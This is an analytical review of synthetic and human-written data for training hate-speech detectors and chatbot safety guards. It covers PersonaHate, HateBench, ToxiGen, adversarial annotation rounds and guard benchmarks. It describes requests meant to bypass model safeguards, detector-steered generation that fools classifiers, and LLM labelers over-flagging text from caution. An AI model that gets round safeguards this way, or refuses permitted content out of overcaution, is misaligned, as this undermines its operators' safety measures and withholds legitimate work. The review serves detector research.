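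After removing refusals, the researchers had 791,283 texts. Four language models and two moderation tools, OpenAI Moderation and Meta's Llama Guard 3, classified each one. The researchers counted a text as hateful if at least four of the six classified it that way, which happened for 109,788 texts (13.9%). The training set contains up to 1,000 hateful texts per group and an equal number of harmless ones, 67,452 texts in all. Only two groups, atheists and heterosexual people, had fewer than 1,000 hateful texts. Generating the collection took about $120 in fees and 40 hours on a graphics processor.

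### Compliance without much hate

The generators differed greatly in how many requests they answered and how often the judges found their answers hateful. The last column is the product of the published figures.

| Generator | Requests answered | Hateful share of answers | Hateful texts (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.2% | 18.7% | 28,800 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 89.7% | 15.3% | 21,300 |
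| Mistral 7B | 78.9% | 15.1% | 18,500 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 71.4% | 15.2% | 16,900 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.5% | 3.6% | 3,900 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67.1% | 17.5% | 18,200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.1% | 3.9% | 1,200 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.3% | 4.3% | 800 |

GPT-4o-mini answered slightly more requests than Qwen, but its answers were hateful only about a fifth as often. Because half the requests asked for positive views, even a fully compliant model would be unlikely to produce hateful text more than 50% of the time. If GPT-4o-mini refused only negative requests and none of its positive texts were hateful, then about 12% of its negative texts were hateful, compared with about 37% for Llama. GPT-4o-mini therefore seems to have softened much of what it agreed to write, although a negative opinion about a group isn't always hate speech and the judges may have missed some subtle hostility.

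The researchers also lost harmless text to refusals. Claude 3 Haiku failed to answer at least three-quarters of the requests for positive views.

The three commercial models wrote a fifth of all the texts but only about 5% of the hateful ones, so most of the hateful examples must have come from the five small open models. The dataset therefore relies less on a mixture of companies and safety policies than one would expect from the number of generators.

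Newer commercial models may produce even less hate speech. In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had six models write about the same 34 groups, using simple requests with and without attempts to bypass the models' safeguards. Three of the researchers labelled the resulting 7,838 texts, called HateBenchSet, by hand. GPT-4 wrote 321 of the texts labelled hateful. When *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* repeated the procedure in 2026, GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b produced no hateful texts, while a small Mistral model produced 1,253 from 1,836 requests.

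### Did the profiles make the texts more varied?

*PersonaHate* compared texts that GPT-4o-mini wrote with and without speaker profiles. The average distance between two texts, which measures how much their meanings differ, was 0.42 without profiles and 0.58 with them. But in a separate test, GPT-4o-mini refused 96% of direct requests and 30% of requests with a profile. The texts written without profiles may therefore come from the few unusual requests it didn't refuse, which makes the comparison less reliable.

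Profiles have had a smaller effect elsewhere. In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) gave two large models 100 creative-writing tasks with 100 PersonaHub profiles. The profiles made the wording somewhat more varied, mainly in larger models, but a detailed profile worked no better than a brief one, such as a job title. For Llama 3.3 70B, a length limit increased variety more than a profile did. *PersonaHate* mostly used models about a tenth of that size, though it also asked for short texts.

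Profiles based on 4chan produced hateful text more often than general profiles, but their texts contained fewer different words (2,847 per 1,000 texts, compared with 3,412). The published rates of hateful text, 21.3% and 6.8%, can't be exact, because both exceed the overall rate of 3.6% for GPT-4o-mini, the model that wrote these texts. If 4chan profiles do produce hateful text more often, a developer has to balance the amount of hateful text against the variety of its wording, and mixing the two sources is a reasonable compromise.

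The vocabulary comparison with HateBenchSet is also uncertain. *PersonaHate* had 85% more distinct words in samples of 5,000 texts, but only 22% more in samples of 7,838. HateBenchSet's vocabulary appears to double when the sample grows by 57%, which is hard to reconcile with Heaps' law, under which vocabulary grows more slowly than the amount of text.

Neither comparison counted insults or included human-written posts. The models may have varied the opinions, occupations and phrasing while using the same few slurs, as the models without refusals did in the detoxification experiment.

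### What human readers found

Human readers thought people had written 59.0% of the generated texts, compared with 77.5% of real posts from HateXplain. On a five-point scale of naturalness, the generated texts averaged 4.06 and the real posts 4.47. Three people judged each of the 400 texts.

These texts probably fooled readers more often than the paraphrases that Casula and colleagues studied, but their annotators had more experience with machine-written text. A passage can also sound natural without resembling real abuse. Asking readers to compare only hateful texts and rate their severity would have tested sanitization more directly.

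In another check, three people labelled each of 400 texts as hateful or harmless. The automatic judges' label matched the majority's on 87.0% of the texts. It matched on 276 of the 281 texts where all three people agreed, but on only about 72 of the other 119, or 61%. The judges were thus reliable on clear cases but only somewhat better than chance on doubtful ones. The researchers deliberately sampled texts with different levels of agreement between the judges, so the error rate across the whole collection may be lower.

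The readers did not check whether each text attacked the group the researchers had requested. This check would have been useful because Casula found that even a generator with mostly correct labels often failed to target the requested group.

### Scores on machine-written and human-written posts

The researchers trained four encoders on the 67,452 texts and tested them on HateBenchSet, HateXplain, Davidson and Measuring Hate Speech. The scores below are F1 for the hateful class, in percent.

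DeBERTa-v3 scored 88.9 on HateBenchSet, 78.8 on Davidson, 71.3 on HateXplain and 70.9 on Measuring Hate Speech. Its average on the three human-written benchmarks was 73.7, almost four points below the published average of 77.5 for all four. HateBenchSet resembles the training data most closely, because language models wrote both and both use the same 34 groups.

A detector that scores well on HateBenchSet may still do poorly on posts written by people. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder, scored 86.8 on HateBenchSet but only 57.3 on HateXplain. About 43% of the HateXplain posts were hateful, by an estimate from the paper's other figures, so flagging every post would have scored about 60.

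Machine-written hate may be easier to detect. Shen and colleagues tested eight detectors, which generally did better on generated text than on human posts. Google's Perspective API, for example, had a macro-F1 of 0.88 on text from GPT-3.5 and 0.68 on human posts. Text from GPT-4 was an exception. Perspective scored 0.62 on it, partly because GPT-4 often swore in harmless texts. The 2026 replication also found lower scores on human posts.

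The researchers then fine-tuned existing hate-speech detectors and general language models on the same synthetic texts. The last column covers only the human-written benchmarks, which the published averages combine with HateBenchSet.

| Model | All four benchmarks | HateBenchSet | Average of the three human-written benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | 71.1 → 75.4 | 75.4 → 86.8 | 69.6 → 71.6 |
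| Detoxify-RoBERTa | 71.4 → 74.2 | 78.1 → 87.1 | 69.1 → 69.8 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 75.2 → 77.3 | 79.4 → 87.8 | 73.8 → 73.8 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 78.5 → 79.0 | 82.7 → 87.1 | 77.1 → 76.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.9 → 78.7 | 79.5 → 86.1 | 37.3 → 76.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7 → 78.4 | 78.3 → 85.8 | 68.2 → 75.9 |

For the four existing detectors, most of the gain came from HateBenchSet. LFTW-RoBERTa, whose original training included examples written to fool earlier detectors, gained 2.1 points on the published average but nothing on human posts. Cardiff-RoBERTa gained half a point on the published average but lost 0.8 on human posts. The paper reports statistically significant improvements for all four, but the significance tests used averages that include HateBenchSet.

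Cardiff-RoBERTa is unusually hard to improve on these benchmarks. Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, trained it on tweets from 13 datasets, including all three human-written benchmarks. Its original score of 90.8 on Davidson is therefore an in-distribution result, and the drop to 84.6 may mean it lost some of what it learned from that dataset. It improved on the other two human-written benchmarks by 2.4 and 1.3 points.

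The general language models improved much more. Llama 3.1 8B gained 7.7 points on human posts, about as much as on HateBenchSet, so synthetic text can help a model detect human-written hate. But nobody had fine-tuned these models specifically for hate-speech detection before, so human-written examples might have helped as much or more.

### Prompting a large model instead

A developer can also skip the training data and ask a large language model whether each post is hateful. Several prompted models did better than DeBERTa-v3 on human-written posts but were much slower.

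| Detector | HateBenchSet | Average of the three human-written benchmarks | Texts per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.1 | 78.4 | 16.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 88.8 | 77.7 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.2 | 76.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.8 | 75.9 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 75.2 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.1 | 68.5 | 1.5 |
| DeBERTa-v3, trained on *PersonaHate* | 88.9 | 73.7 | 520 |

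DeBERTa-v3 scored almost five points below the two best models on human posts but processed more than 30 times as many texts per second as either. A platform that must check every message may find the lower score acceptable. If the models had been tested only on HateBenchSet, DeBERTa-v3 would have looked just as good as the large models.

A more capable language model doesn't necessarily detect hate speech better. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score on HateXplain, 87.5, but scored only 48.0 on Measuring Hate Speech. The gap suggests that the model's criteria for hate speech fit the HateXplain labels much better than the Measuring Hate Speech labels.

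Models also make opposite kinds of mistakes. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found that a Mistral model labelled 60.4% of non-hateful tweets as hate speech but missed only 5.1% of the hateful ones. Zephyr mislabelled fewer non-hateful tweets (23.9%) but missed more hateful ones (31.6%). Developers who use a model to detect hate, or to label training data, need to know which mistakes it tends to make.

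### Several generators instead of one

DeBERTa-v3 improved when its training text came from several generators, even when the amount of text stayed the same. This is the best evidence in *PersonaHate* that variety helps. Every training set in the table had equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts.

| Training texts | Generators | Target groups | All four benchmarks | Average of the three human-written benchmarks |
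|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 64.5 | 58.1 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 1 | 70.8 | 65.9 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 34 | 72.6 | 67.7 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 5 | 72.4 | 67.3 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 34 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 5 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| 51,000 | 1 | 34 | 76.5 | 72.6 |
| 67,000 | 8 | 34 | 77.6 | 73.6 |

Going from one generator to eight raised the average score on human posts by about eight points with 2,000 texts and five points with 10,000. Both gains were larger than those on the four-benchmark average. One likely reason is that mixing generators makes patterns typical of any single model less useful for predicting the label.

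The advantage of mixing generators was much smaller with more data. The largest single-generator set came within one point of the full set, which was also about a third larger. A balanced set of 51,000 texts needs about 25,500 hateful ones, and only Llama 3.1 8B wrote that many. A developer who has one very compliant generator may therefore get most of the benefit by generating more text with it. Training on each generator's texts separately would show whether the smaller experiments improved because of the mixture or because the single generator was a poor choice.

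Covering more target groups also helped, though less than the paper's headline comparison suggests. The paper reports a gain of 10.2 points from covering all 34 groups instead of one, but that figure matches a comparison between a set of 2,000 texts and a set of 10,000. When both sets had 10,000 texts, going from five groups to 34 added 2.3 points overall and 2.8 on human-written posts.

The same problem affects a test on 12 groups for which Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a very small language model, had detected hate speech poorly. Training on about 2,000 texts about the relevant group raised its average F1 from 28.1 to 55.6, while training on the full dataset raised it to 79.9. The researchers attribute the difference to learning from texts about other groups, but the full dataset was also more than 30 times larger. They ran this test only on machine-written text, so it doesn't show whether people in those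 groups would be better protected on a real platform.

### Adapting to new topics

Generated text could be especially useful when a new kind of hate appears and nobody has had time to label real posts. *PersonaHate* tested this with 540 synthetic examples. Its experiment came closer than the GameTox competition to testing whether a detector can recognise an unfamiliar movement, but that test is still missing.

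The test posts came from Vishwamitra, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Moderating New Waves of Online Hate with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their benchmark, which *PersonaHate* calls New-Wave Hate, has 4,000 human-labelled tweets, 1,647 of them hateful, about Covid-19, the attack on the US Capitol and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. None of the four commercial moderation tools tested on these tweets scored an F1 above 0.38, and the best one caught only 31% of the hateful tweets.

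*PersonaHate* used 200 speaker profiles to generate texts about six topics, including masks, vaccines and prejudice against Asian people. Fine-tuning on 540 of these texts raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 61.0 to 76.7, Cardiff-RoBERTa's from 61.1 to 72.7 and LFTW-RoBERTa's from 63.2 to 69.9. The best prompted model, GPT-4o-mini, scored 69.8. Flagging every tweet would score about 58, only slightly below Llama's score before fine-tuning.

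The gains may have come partly from learning a different definition of hate. GPT-4o-mini scored 85.5 on anti-Asian hate, slightly better than the fine-tuned Llama's 83.8, but only 39.0 on hate about masks, where Llama scored 70.4. Most definitions of hate speech protect ethnic groups but not people who refuse to wear masks. Vishwamitra and colleagues used a broader definition that can include political groups and individuals. A prompted model might do better if the prompt explained this definition.

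In one proposed method, a large model answers a series of questions about each post. A program adds new targets and derogatory terms to the questions as they appear, so the model doesn't need retraining. *PersonaHate* didn't compare its fine-tuned detectors with this method.

The paper says the commercial models scored low because they missed most of the hateful posts on some topics. For example, it reports a recall of 3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on masks. F1 can't exceed about 6 at that recall, but the paper's table gives 28.2, so at least one of the figures is wrong or measures something else.

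The generators had probably also seen extensive discussion of these events in training, since the tweets date from December 2019 to December 2022, before any of the eight models was released. Cardiff-RoBERTa had also trained on about 3,000 tweets from a dataset on prejudice against East Asians during the pandemic. The experiment shows that generated text can update an older detector, but not that a generator can write convincing hate about events it has never encountered.

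Fine-tuning the same detectors on 540 real tweets, or on 540 general *PersonaHate* texts, would show how much the topic-specific texts contributed. Without this comparison, it is unclear whether some of the gain came from the detectors flagging posts more readily after training on a set that was half hateful.

### Blind spots passed on by the judges

If several judges make the same error, it can pass the vote and enter the training data. Classifier filtering discards hateful texts it fails to recognise, but the *PersonaHate* procedure labels them harmless and may use them as training examples. A detector could then learn to ignore the kind of hate the judges missed.

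The vote improved only slightly on the best individual judges. On HateXplain, requiring four votes gave an F1 of 82.1, compared with 81.8 for both Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers chose the four-vote rule because it had the best F1 on HateXplain, which was also one of their test benchmarks, so their detectors had a small indirect advantage there.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, explains why adding judges can help so little. If *k* judges make mistakes whose average correlation is *r*, their votes contain about as much information as

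k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent votes. Nine language models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.391 when judging whether one sentence follows from another, so their nine votes were worth about 2.2. The panel had an accuracy of 72.0%, while its best member alone had 71.8%. On another dataset, the panel was 6.5 points worse than its best member.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. If the correlation between the errors of the six judges in *PersonaHate* fell between these two figures, their votes would be equivalent to two or three independent votes. This is only a rough guide, because neither study tested hate speech.

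The choice of judges may have increased the correlation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer are more likely to make the same mistakes. Two of the six judges came from OpenAI and two from Google, and together these four could supply the four votes needed to label a text hateful. Four of the six judges also generated texts, so they sometimes judged their own writing.

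Different models may all miss hate that is presented as a reasonable argument. For *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) turned openly hateful statements into arguments that appeal to values such as safety or tradition without using insults. Encoders, general language models and specialised moderation models all missed more of the hate in this form than in the original statements. In *PersonaHate*, 87,602 texts counted as harmless despite receiving two or three votes for "hateful", and they make up 13% of the texts from which the researchers drew their harmless examples. Some probably were harmless, but having people label a sample would show how many contained disguised hostility.

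Judges can also pass false positives on to a detector. In the 2026 replication of *HateBench*, GPT-5-mini labelled 748 harmless texts as hateful but only 270 hateful texts as harmless. Its F1 was 0.96 on texts about Christians but roughly 0.75 on texts about Asian people and 0.76 on texts about Black people. GPT-5-mini was not a judge in *PersonaHate*, but similar errors by its judges could make a detector less accurate for some groups even if each group had the same number of training examples.

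Real text labeled by language models can have the same problem. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* used four language models to label real web text and warns that the labels inherited the models' biases. It attributes weaker results in Vietnamese and Spanish to the models' focus on English.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find errors that judges share. The 400 texts that people labelled for *PersonaHate* could serve as this set and show which judges failed on the same examples, and whether those examples concerned particular groups or used indirect language.

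### The missing human training set and the missing offensive posts

*PersonaHate* didn't include a detector trained on the same number of human-written posts, though this comparison would be feasible. Antypas and Camacho-Collados combined 83,230 labelled tweets. Removing those that come from the three human-written benchmarks would leave about 62,000, almost as many as the synthetic training set, of which about 21,000 are hateful. The datasets use different definitions and cover some groups poorly, but training DeBERTa-v3 on the remaining tweets would show whether the synthetic texts are a good substitute for human-written posts or merely better than no training data.

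The researchers also removed posts labelled "offensive" from the tests, which cut the Davidson dataset from 24,783 tweets to 5,593. This made the task easier because the removed tweets, which contain insults or slurs but don't count as hate speech, are often the hardest to classify.

False alarms on such tweets could greatly reduce a detector's precision. Suppose a detector catches 80% of the 1,430 hateful tweets in the Davidson dataset and wrongly flags 30% of the 19,190 offensive ones. It would find 1,144 hateful tweets and raise about 5,760 false alarms, so its precision would be at most 17%. None of those false alarms would appear in results on the reduced benchmark. A platform that allows swearing but forbids hate speech would need to test the detector on the offensive tweets before using it.

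## Red-teaming data written by people and by models

Red-teaming data consists of examples that people or models write to make a detector fail and that developers then collect for training or testing. The *PersonaHate* texts don't qualify, because the researchers did not select them for whether they misled a detector. Attacks written by people have helped to build a much better hate-speech detector, while attacks written by a model have helped less. Neither kind resembles what most users write, which is a problem for the classifiers that now screen messages to chatbots.

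### Four rounds of trying to fool a detector

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) trained a RoBERTa detector on 468,928 posts from 11 public datasets. Over four months, trained annotators invented hateful posts that they hoped it would miss and harmless posts that they hoped it would flag. They entered the posts into a web page that immediately showed how the detector classified them. After each round, the researchers retrained the detector with the new posts, and the annotators tried to fool the retrained version.

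The finished dataset has 41,255 posts, 54% of them hateful. The paper calls the posts synthetic because the annotators made them up, but people wrote and labelled them, so they count as gold data.

In the first round, the annotators relied on their own ideas. In the second, they worked from a list of detectors' known weaknesses, such as flagging a harmless post because it contains a swear word. From then on, half of each round's posts were counterfactual examples, edited to reverse the label. In the last two rounds, the annotators also looked for real hate online and substantially rewrote what they found.

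| Round | Posts | Posts that fooled the detector | Hateful posts missed | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,157 | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 9,996 | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| 3 | 9,950 | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 10,152 | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% |

The paper's prose reverses the last two columns, but only the order shown here fits the first round's overall rate.

The annotators' success rate fell by about half even though they were becoming more skilled, so the detector probably improved more than the figures show. But progress nearly stopped between the last two rounds. Across all the rounds with labelled types of hate, the detectors were fooled by 55% of posts that supported hateful groups or events, 46% of posts with indirect hostility, and 18% of threats.

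On HateCheck, accuracy rose from 60% for the first detector to 95% for the fourth, which classified 95% of the hateful sentences and 93% of the harmless ones correctly. That corresponds to a macro-F1 of about 0.94, far above the 0.603 to 0.665 of the detectors trained on unfiltered paraphrases. Flagging more sentences can't explain this result, because it would also misclassify more of the harmless ones. The second detector did flag too much, classifying 91% of the hateful sentences but only 67% of the harmless ones correctly, and the later rounds corrected this.

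HateCheck was not a fully independent test. Two of the four researchers had helped create it, and the weaknesses they listed overlapped with those it tests. They found 21 posts in their dataset that matched HateCheck sentences except for capitalization and punctuation.

Their own test posts give a more cautious estimate. About half of those posts came from annotators who had written none of the training posts. On posts from the last round, the first detector had a macro-F1 of 60.9. The fourth had 76.0, although it had not trained on any posts from that round.

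Asking people to invent attacks was not enough on its own. A detector trained only on first-round posts scored 92.2 on other posts from that round but 52.4 on posts from the last round, worse than the original detector. One trained only on second-round posts scored 74.9. The second round introduced both the list of weaknesses and the counterfactual examples, so the results don't show which helped more.

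### ToxiGen: a detector steers the writer

For *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write more than six times as many texts. The dataset has 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half labelled toxic and half harmless. The researchers collected example sentences from hate forums, Reddit, blogs and news articles, and had GPT-3 imitate a set of examples about one group at a time. They wanted implicit hate, and by their count 98.2% of the statements contain no slurs or other profanity. Because slurs are missing by design, the dataset is a poor test of whether GPT-3 would have left them out anyway.

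GPT-3 generated 14,174 statements with steering from an existing detector, HateBERT. HateBERT scored possible continuations during generation, and the procedure favoured those it would misclassify. In a comparison based on 125 prompts, HateBERT misclassified 26.4% of the steered statements, compared with 16.8% of those GPT-3 generated without steering.

The steering also made many statements harmless. Human raters agreed with the toxic label for 67.7% of the unsteered statements but only 40.3% of the steered ones. The procedure was meant to produce toxic text that HateBERT would classify as harmless, but it often produced text that really was harmless. These statements kept their toxic labels, so the search for difficult examples also created label flips. Even without steering, about a third of the toxic labels were wrong, almost the same share as in the output of the fine-tuned GPT-2 generators.

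In a larger check, three people read each of 792 statements, and the majority thought a person had written 90.5% of them.

Hartvigsen and colleagues then fine-tuned HateBERT and another detector, ToxDectRoBERTa, on the statements. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector scores a random toxic text higher than a random harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5. The first three tests use human-written posts, and the third is the dataset by Vidgen and colleagues.

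| Test data | HateBERT | ToxDectRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames | 0.60 → 0.71 | 0.65 → 0.70 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 0.60 → 0.67 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| *Learning from the Worst* | 0.47 → 0.66 | 0.49 → 0.54 |
| *ToxiGen* | 0.57 → 0.96 | 0.57 → 0.93 |

Training on the generated statements improved every score, but scores rose much more on other generated statements than on human posts. ToxDectRoBERTa remained barely better than chance against attacks written by people.

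Steering seems to have added little. Detectors trained only on steered statements had the same average AUC on the human-written tests, 0.61, as detectors trained only on an equal amount of unsteered text. Combining the two sets raised the average to 0.66 but also doubled the amount of training text.

### When users write to a chatbot

Companies that run chatbots use classifiers, often called guards, to screen users' messages and the chatbot's answers for abuse and other content, such as advice on crime or self-harm. People tend to state their opinions directly on social media, whereas they ask a chatbot questions or give it instructions. A polite request for a racist joke contains no insult, so a detector trained on hostile posts may miss it.

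For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) sampled 10,166 messages that users had sent to a public demonstration of the chatbot Vicuna in the spring of 2023, and classified 7.1% of them as toxic. Google's Perspective API caught only 2.7% of the toxic messages, OpenAI's moderation tool 11.7% and ToxDectRoBERTa 22.4%. HateBERT caught 77.3%, but only 6.3% of the messages it flagged were toxic. Some of the misses may reflect differences in what each tool is meant to flag.

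The researchers also trained RoBERTa on several datasets, including Jigsaw (comments people wrote online) and ConvAbuse (conversations with earlier chatbots). They tested each version on half of the chatbot messages.

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | 57.1 | 19.0 | 28.4 |
| *ToxiGen* | 20.4 | 61.3 | 30.5 |
| ConvAbuse | 59.5 | 46.7 | 51.6 |
| Six earlier datasets combined | 50.2 | 37.2 | 42.7 |
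| The other half of *ToxicChat* | 75.9 | 68.7 | 72.1 |

Detectors trained on human comments (Jigsaw) and on generated statements (*ToxiGen*) had almost the same F1 but made opposite mistakes. The Jigsaw detector missed four-fifths of the toxic messages. About four-fifths of the messages flagged by the *ToxiGen* detector were harmless, possibly because a high share of the statements in *ToxiGen* are labeled toxic, many of them wrongly.

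The ToxicChat detector had the advantage of being tested on the same kind of data it was trained on, but its training set had only about 5,000 messages, roughly 360 of them toxic. This small sample of real messages produced a better detector than much larger datasets from elsewhere did. ConvAbuse, the earlier dataset closest to the new task, came second.

OpenAI had run into the same difficulty before ChatGPT existed. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that models trained on public datasets did poorly on the company's own traffic, where texts were usually much longer. Hateful content with threats made up 0.017% of sampled prompts, or about one in 6,000. A random sample would contain almost none, so the team used its current detector to pick out messages that looked harmful or uncertain, and had people label those.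 This method found up to 22 times as many harmful examples as random sampling.

The team used generated text to correct particular mistakes. An early version of the detector classified the words "black women" as hateful, so they added sentences built from templates that made the same criticism of a group of people or of an object, such as a black blanket. The detector then could not infer the label from the criticism alone or from the word "black" alone. Adding 69,000 of these examples raised its score for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, on a measure that combines precision and recall at every threshold.

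When Markov and colleagues generated twice as many examples as they had labelled by hand, and took the labels from the prompts, the detector got worse. They suspect that incorrect labels were the cause. Generated text might have been more useful to a team with little hand-labelled data.

### What goes into a guard today

Developers can have people write and label examples, collect them from real conversations, or generate them, according to *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025). Recent guards combine the three in very different proportions, which their developers don't always publish.

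*ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the clearest accounts of where its training data came from. Of its 56,653 training examples, 19,907 (35%) contain model-generated prompts about finance, medicine and law. The other 36,746 use prompts from real chatbot conversations and human-written safety datasets, although models wrote many of the answers. To give the generator a specialist vocabulary, the team collected terms from Wikipedia and kept 2,646 after people checked them. One is "haircut", which in finance means a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk. A guard that doesn't recognise this meaning could miss a request for help hiding a haircut.

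The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a much larger dataset for Alibaba's guard, with more than 1.19 million human-labelled and generated examples, but doesn't give the number generated. The developers gave their models example prompts and keywords for each kind of harm, and generated similar-looking harmless prompts so that the guard wouldn't rely on sentence structure. Safety-trained models rarely wrote unsafe answers, so the developers took these from models without that training. Sanitization is therefore a practical problem for guard developers too, but the report doesn't measure whether the answers they obtained were realistic.

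Generated text is a major part of the training data for the gaming platform Roblox. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a model wrote prompts from the platform's safety policy because prompts from existing datasets would have been less varied. Working from the policy ensures that the data covers every rule, but a policy contains little of the slang players use when they break the rules. *Libra* (2025) describes a Chinese guard trained first on about 240,000 generated examples and then fine-tuned on real-world data, which may correct some of the first stage's errors.

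Data from real users can also make up a tiny part of a large collection. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) combines more than 55 public datasets into 200,314 training queries. Only 384 of these, less than 0.2%, come from *ToxicChat*, and 1,007 come from *ToxiGen*. One collection of adversarial prompts contributes 50,000.

If nearly all the harmful examples in a mixed dataset are generated and nearly all the harmless ones are real, a guard could learn to recognise machine writing instead of harm. *Fence* (2026) includes instructions for a judge that has to tell real, safe prompts from generated, harmful ones. The instructions list signs such as vagueness, unnatural coherence and technical terms used without understanding. If a judge can separate the two kinds by style, a guard probably can too, and it would then miss harmful messages that sound like ordinary users.

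Model-written labels can add to the errors. Kath and colleagues cite research in which Llama-2 Chat and GPT-3.5 labelled too many texts as abusive, apparently because their safety training had made them cautious.

### Generated tests and real messages

A guard that does well on generated prompts may do much worse on real messages. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares guards on several tests, including *ToxicChat* and WildGuardTest, which consists largely of generated prompts. It gives F1 scores for harmful prompts, in percent. Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" category, which counts as harmful in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

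| Guard | *ToxicChat* | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 51.3 | 73.0 |
| WildGuard 7B | 70.8 | 88.9 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 72.9 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 68.9 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 82.8 | 85.6 |

Some of the gap comes from how rare toxic messages are in real conversations. Suppose a guard catches 90% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. Its F1 is 0.90 if half the prompts are harmful, but if 7% are, as in *ToxicChat*, the same guard's precision drops to 0.40 and its F1 to 0.56. We therefore can't conclude from the scores alone that generated prompts are unrealistic.

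The choice of test can change which guard looks best. ShieldGemma did slightly better than WildGuard on real messages but 35 points worse on WildGuardTest, which WildGuard's developers created. Qwen3Guard's strict mode did better than its loose mode on the generated prompts but much worse on the real ones.

In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) tested guards on ordinary traffic, using 3,000 randomly chosen messages from Polish users to language models. Two people checked every message that any guard had flagged, and a third settled disagreements. They judged each guard's flags by that guard's own rules. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

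| Guard | Messages flagged | Correctly flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard 0.1B | 85 | 66 | 19 | 78% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 206 | 65 | 141 | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 323 | 44 | 279 | 14% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 581 | 66 | 515 | 11% |

Three of the guards found almost the same number of harmful messages but differed greatly in how many false alarms they raised. Bielik Guard's training data was 6,885 real prompts and social-media posts, rated by more than 1,500 volunteers. HerBERT-PL-Guard is a model of the same size, but its training data includes Polish translations of other safety datasets, such as WildGuard's. The comparison supports using real local data, although the guards also differ in their rules and thresholds. Nobody checked the messages that no guard flagged, so recall is unknown.

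The same paper shows how a constructed test can mislead a developer. An earlier version of Bielik Guard reacted too strongly to mentions of crime, and the team corrected its threshold. On 520 toxic prompts, nearly all about crime, the correction lowered recall from 70% to 56% and F1 from 0.82 to 0.71. On the real messages, it removed 8 correct warnings but also 17 false alarms. The toxic prompts showed only the lost warnings, because a test with almost no harmless messages can't measure a drop in false alarms.

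Tests based on real traffic have the opposite weakness, since they contain few examples of rare threats. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes six test sets that a security company built from messages its guard had misjudged. The largest has 2,034 harmful examples and the smallest only 128. Where real traffic supplied too few harmless examples, the team wrote more. Developers need invented examples for rare threats, but they can't use them to estimate how often a guard will raise false alarms in everyday use.

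### What people contribute and what it costs

Human attackers can change tactics when a detector improves, and they can use expressions they have just found on a hateful forum. But what they write depends on what fools the detector. In Vidgen and colleagues' dataset, threats fell from 7.5% of the hateful posts in the second round to 1.6% in the fourth, while indirect hostility rose from 15% to 29%. Threats were easy for the detector to recognise, so the annotators had little reason to write them. A developer who trained only on the last round's posts would have few threats, as may also happen with posts from a language model, which may refuse to write them.

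Deliberate attacks may also be a small part of what goes wrong with chatbots. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 reported incidents and collected 68 documented conversations in which a chatbot misbehaved. Intentional abuse by users caused 15% of the failures, while flaws in the model caused 76%. Misinformation was the most common problem. Public reports overrepresent embarrassing failures, so these shares don't describe ordinary use either. But they suggest that training a guard mainly on attacks would prepare it for a minority of cases.

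Human-written data can also lack variety when only a few people write it. Some of Vidgen's annotators reused one sentence and changed only the name of the group, partly to cover more groups and partly because the sentence had already fooled the detector. The detector soon learned the pattern, and the researchers banned the practice. They also found that scores dropped substantially when the test posts came from annotators who had not contributed to the training data.

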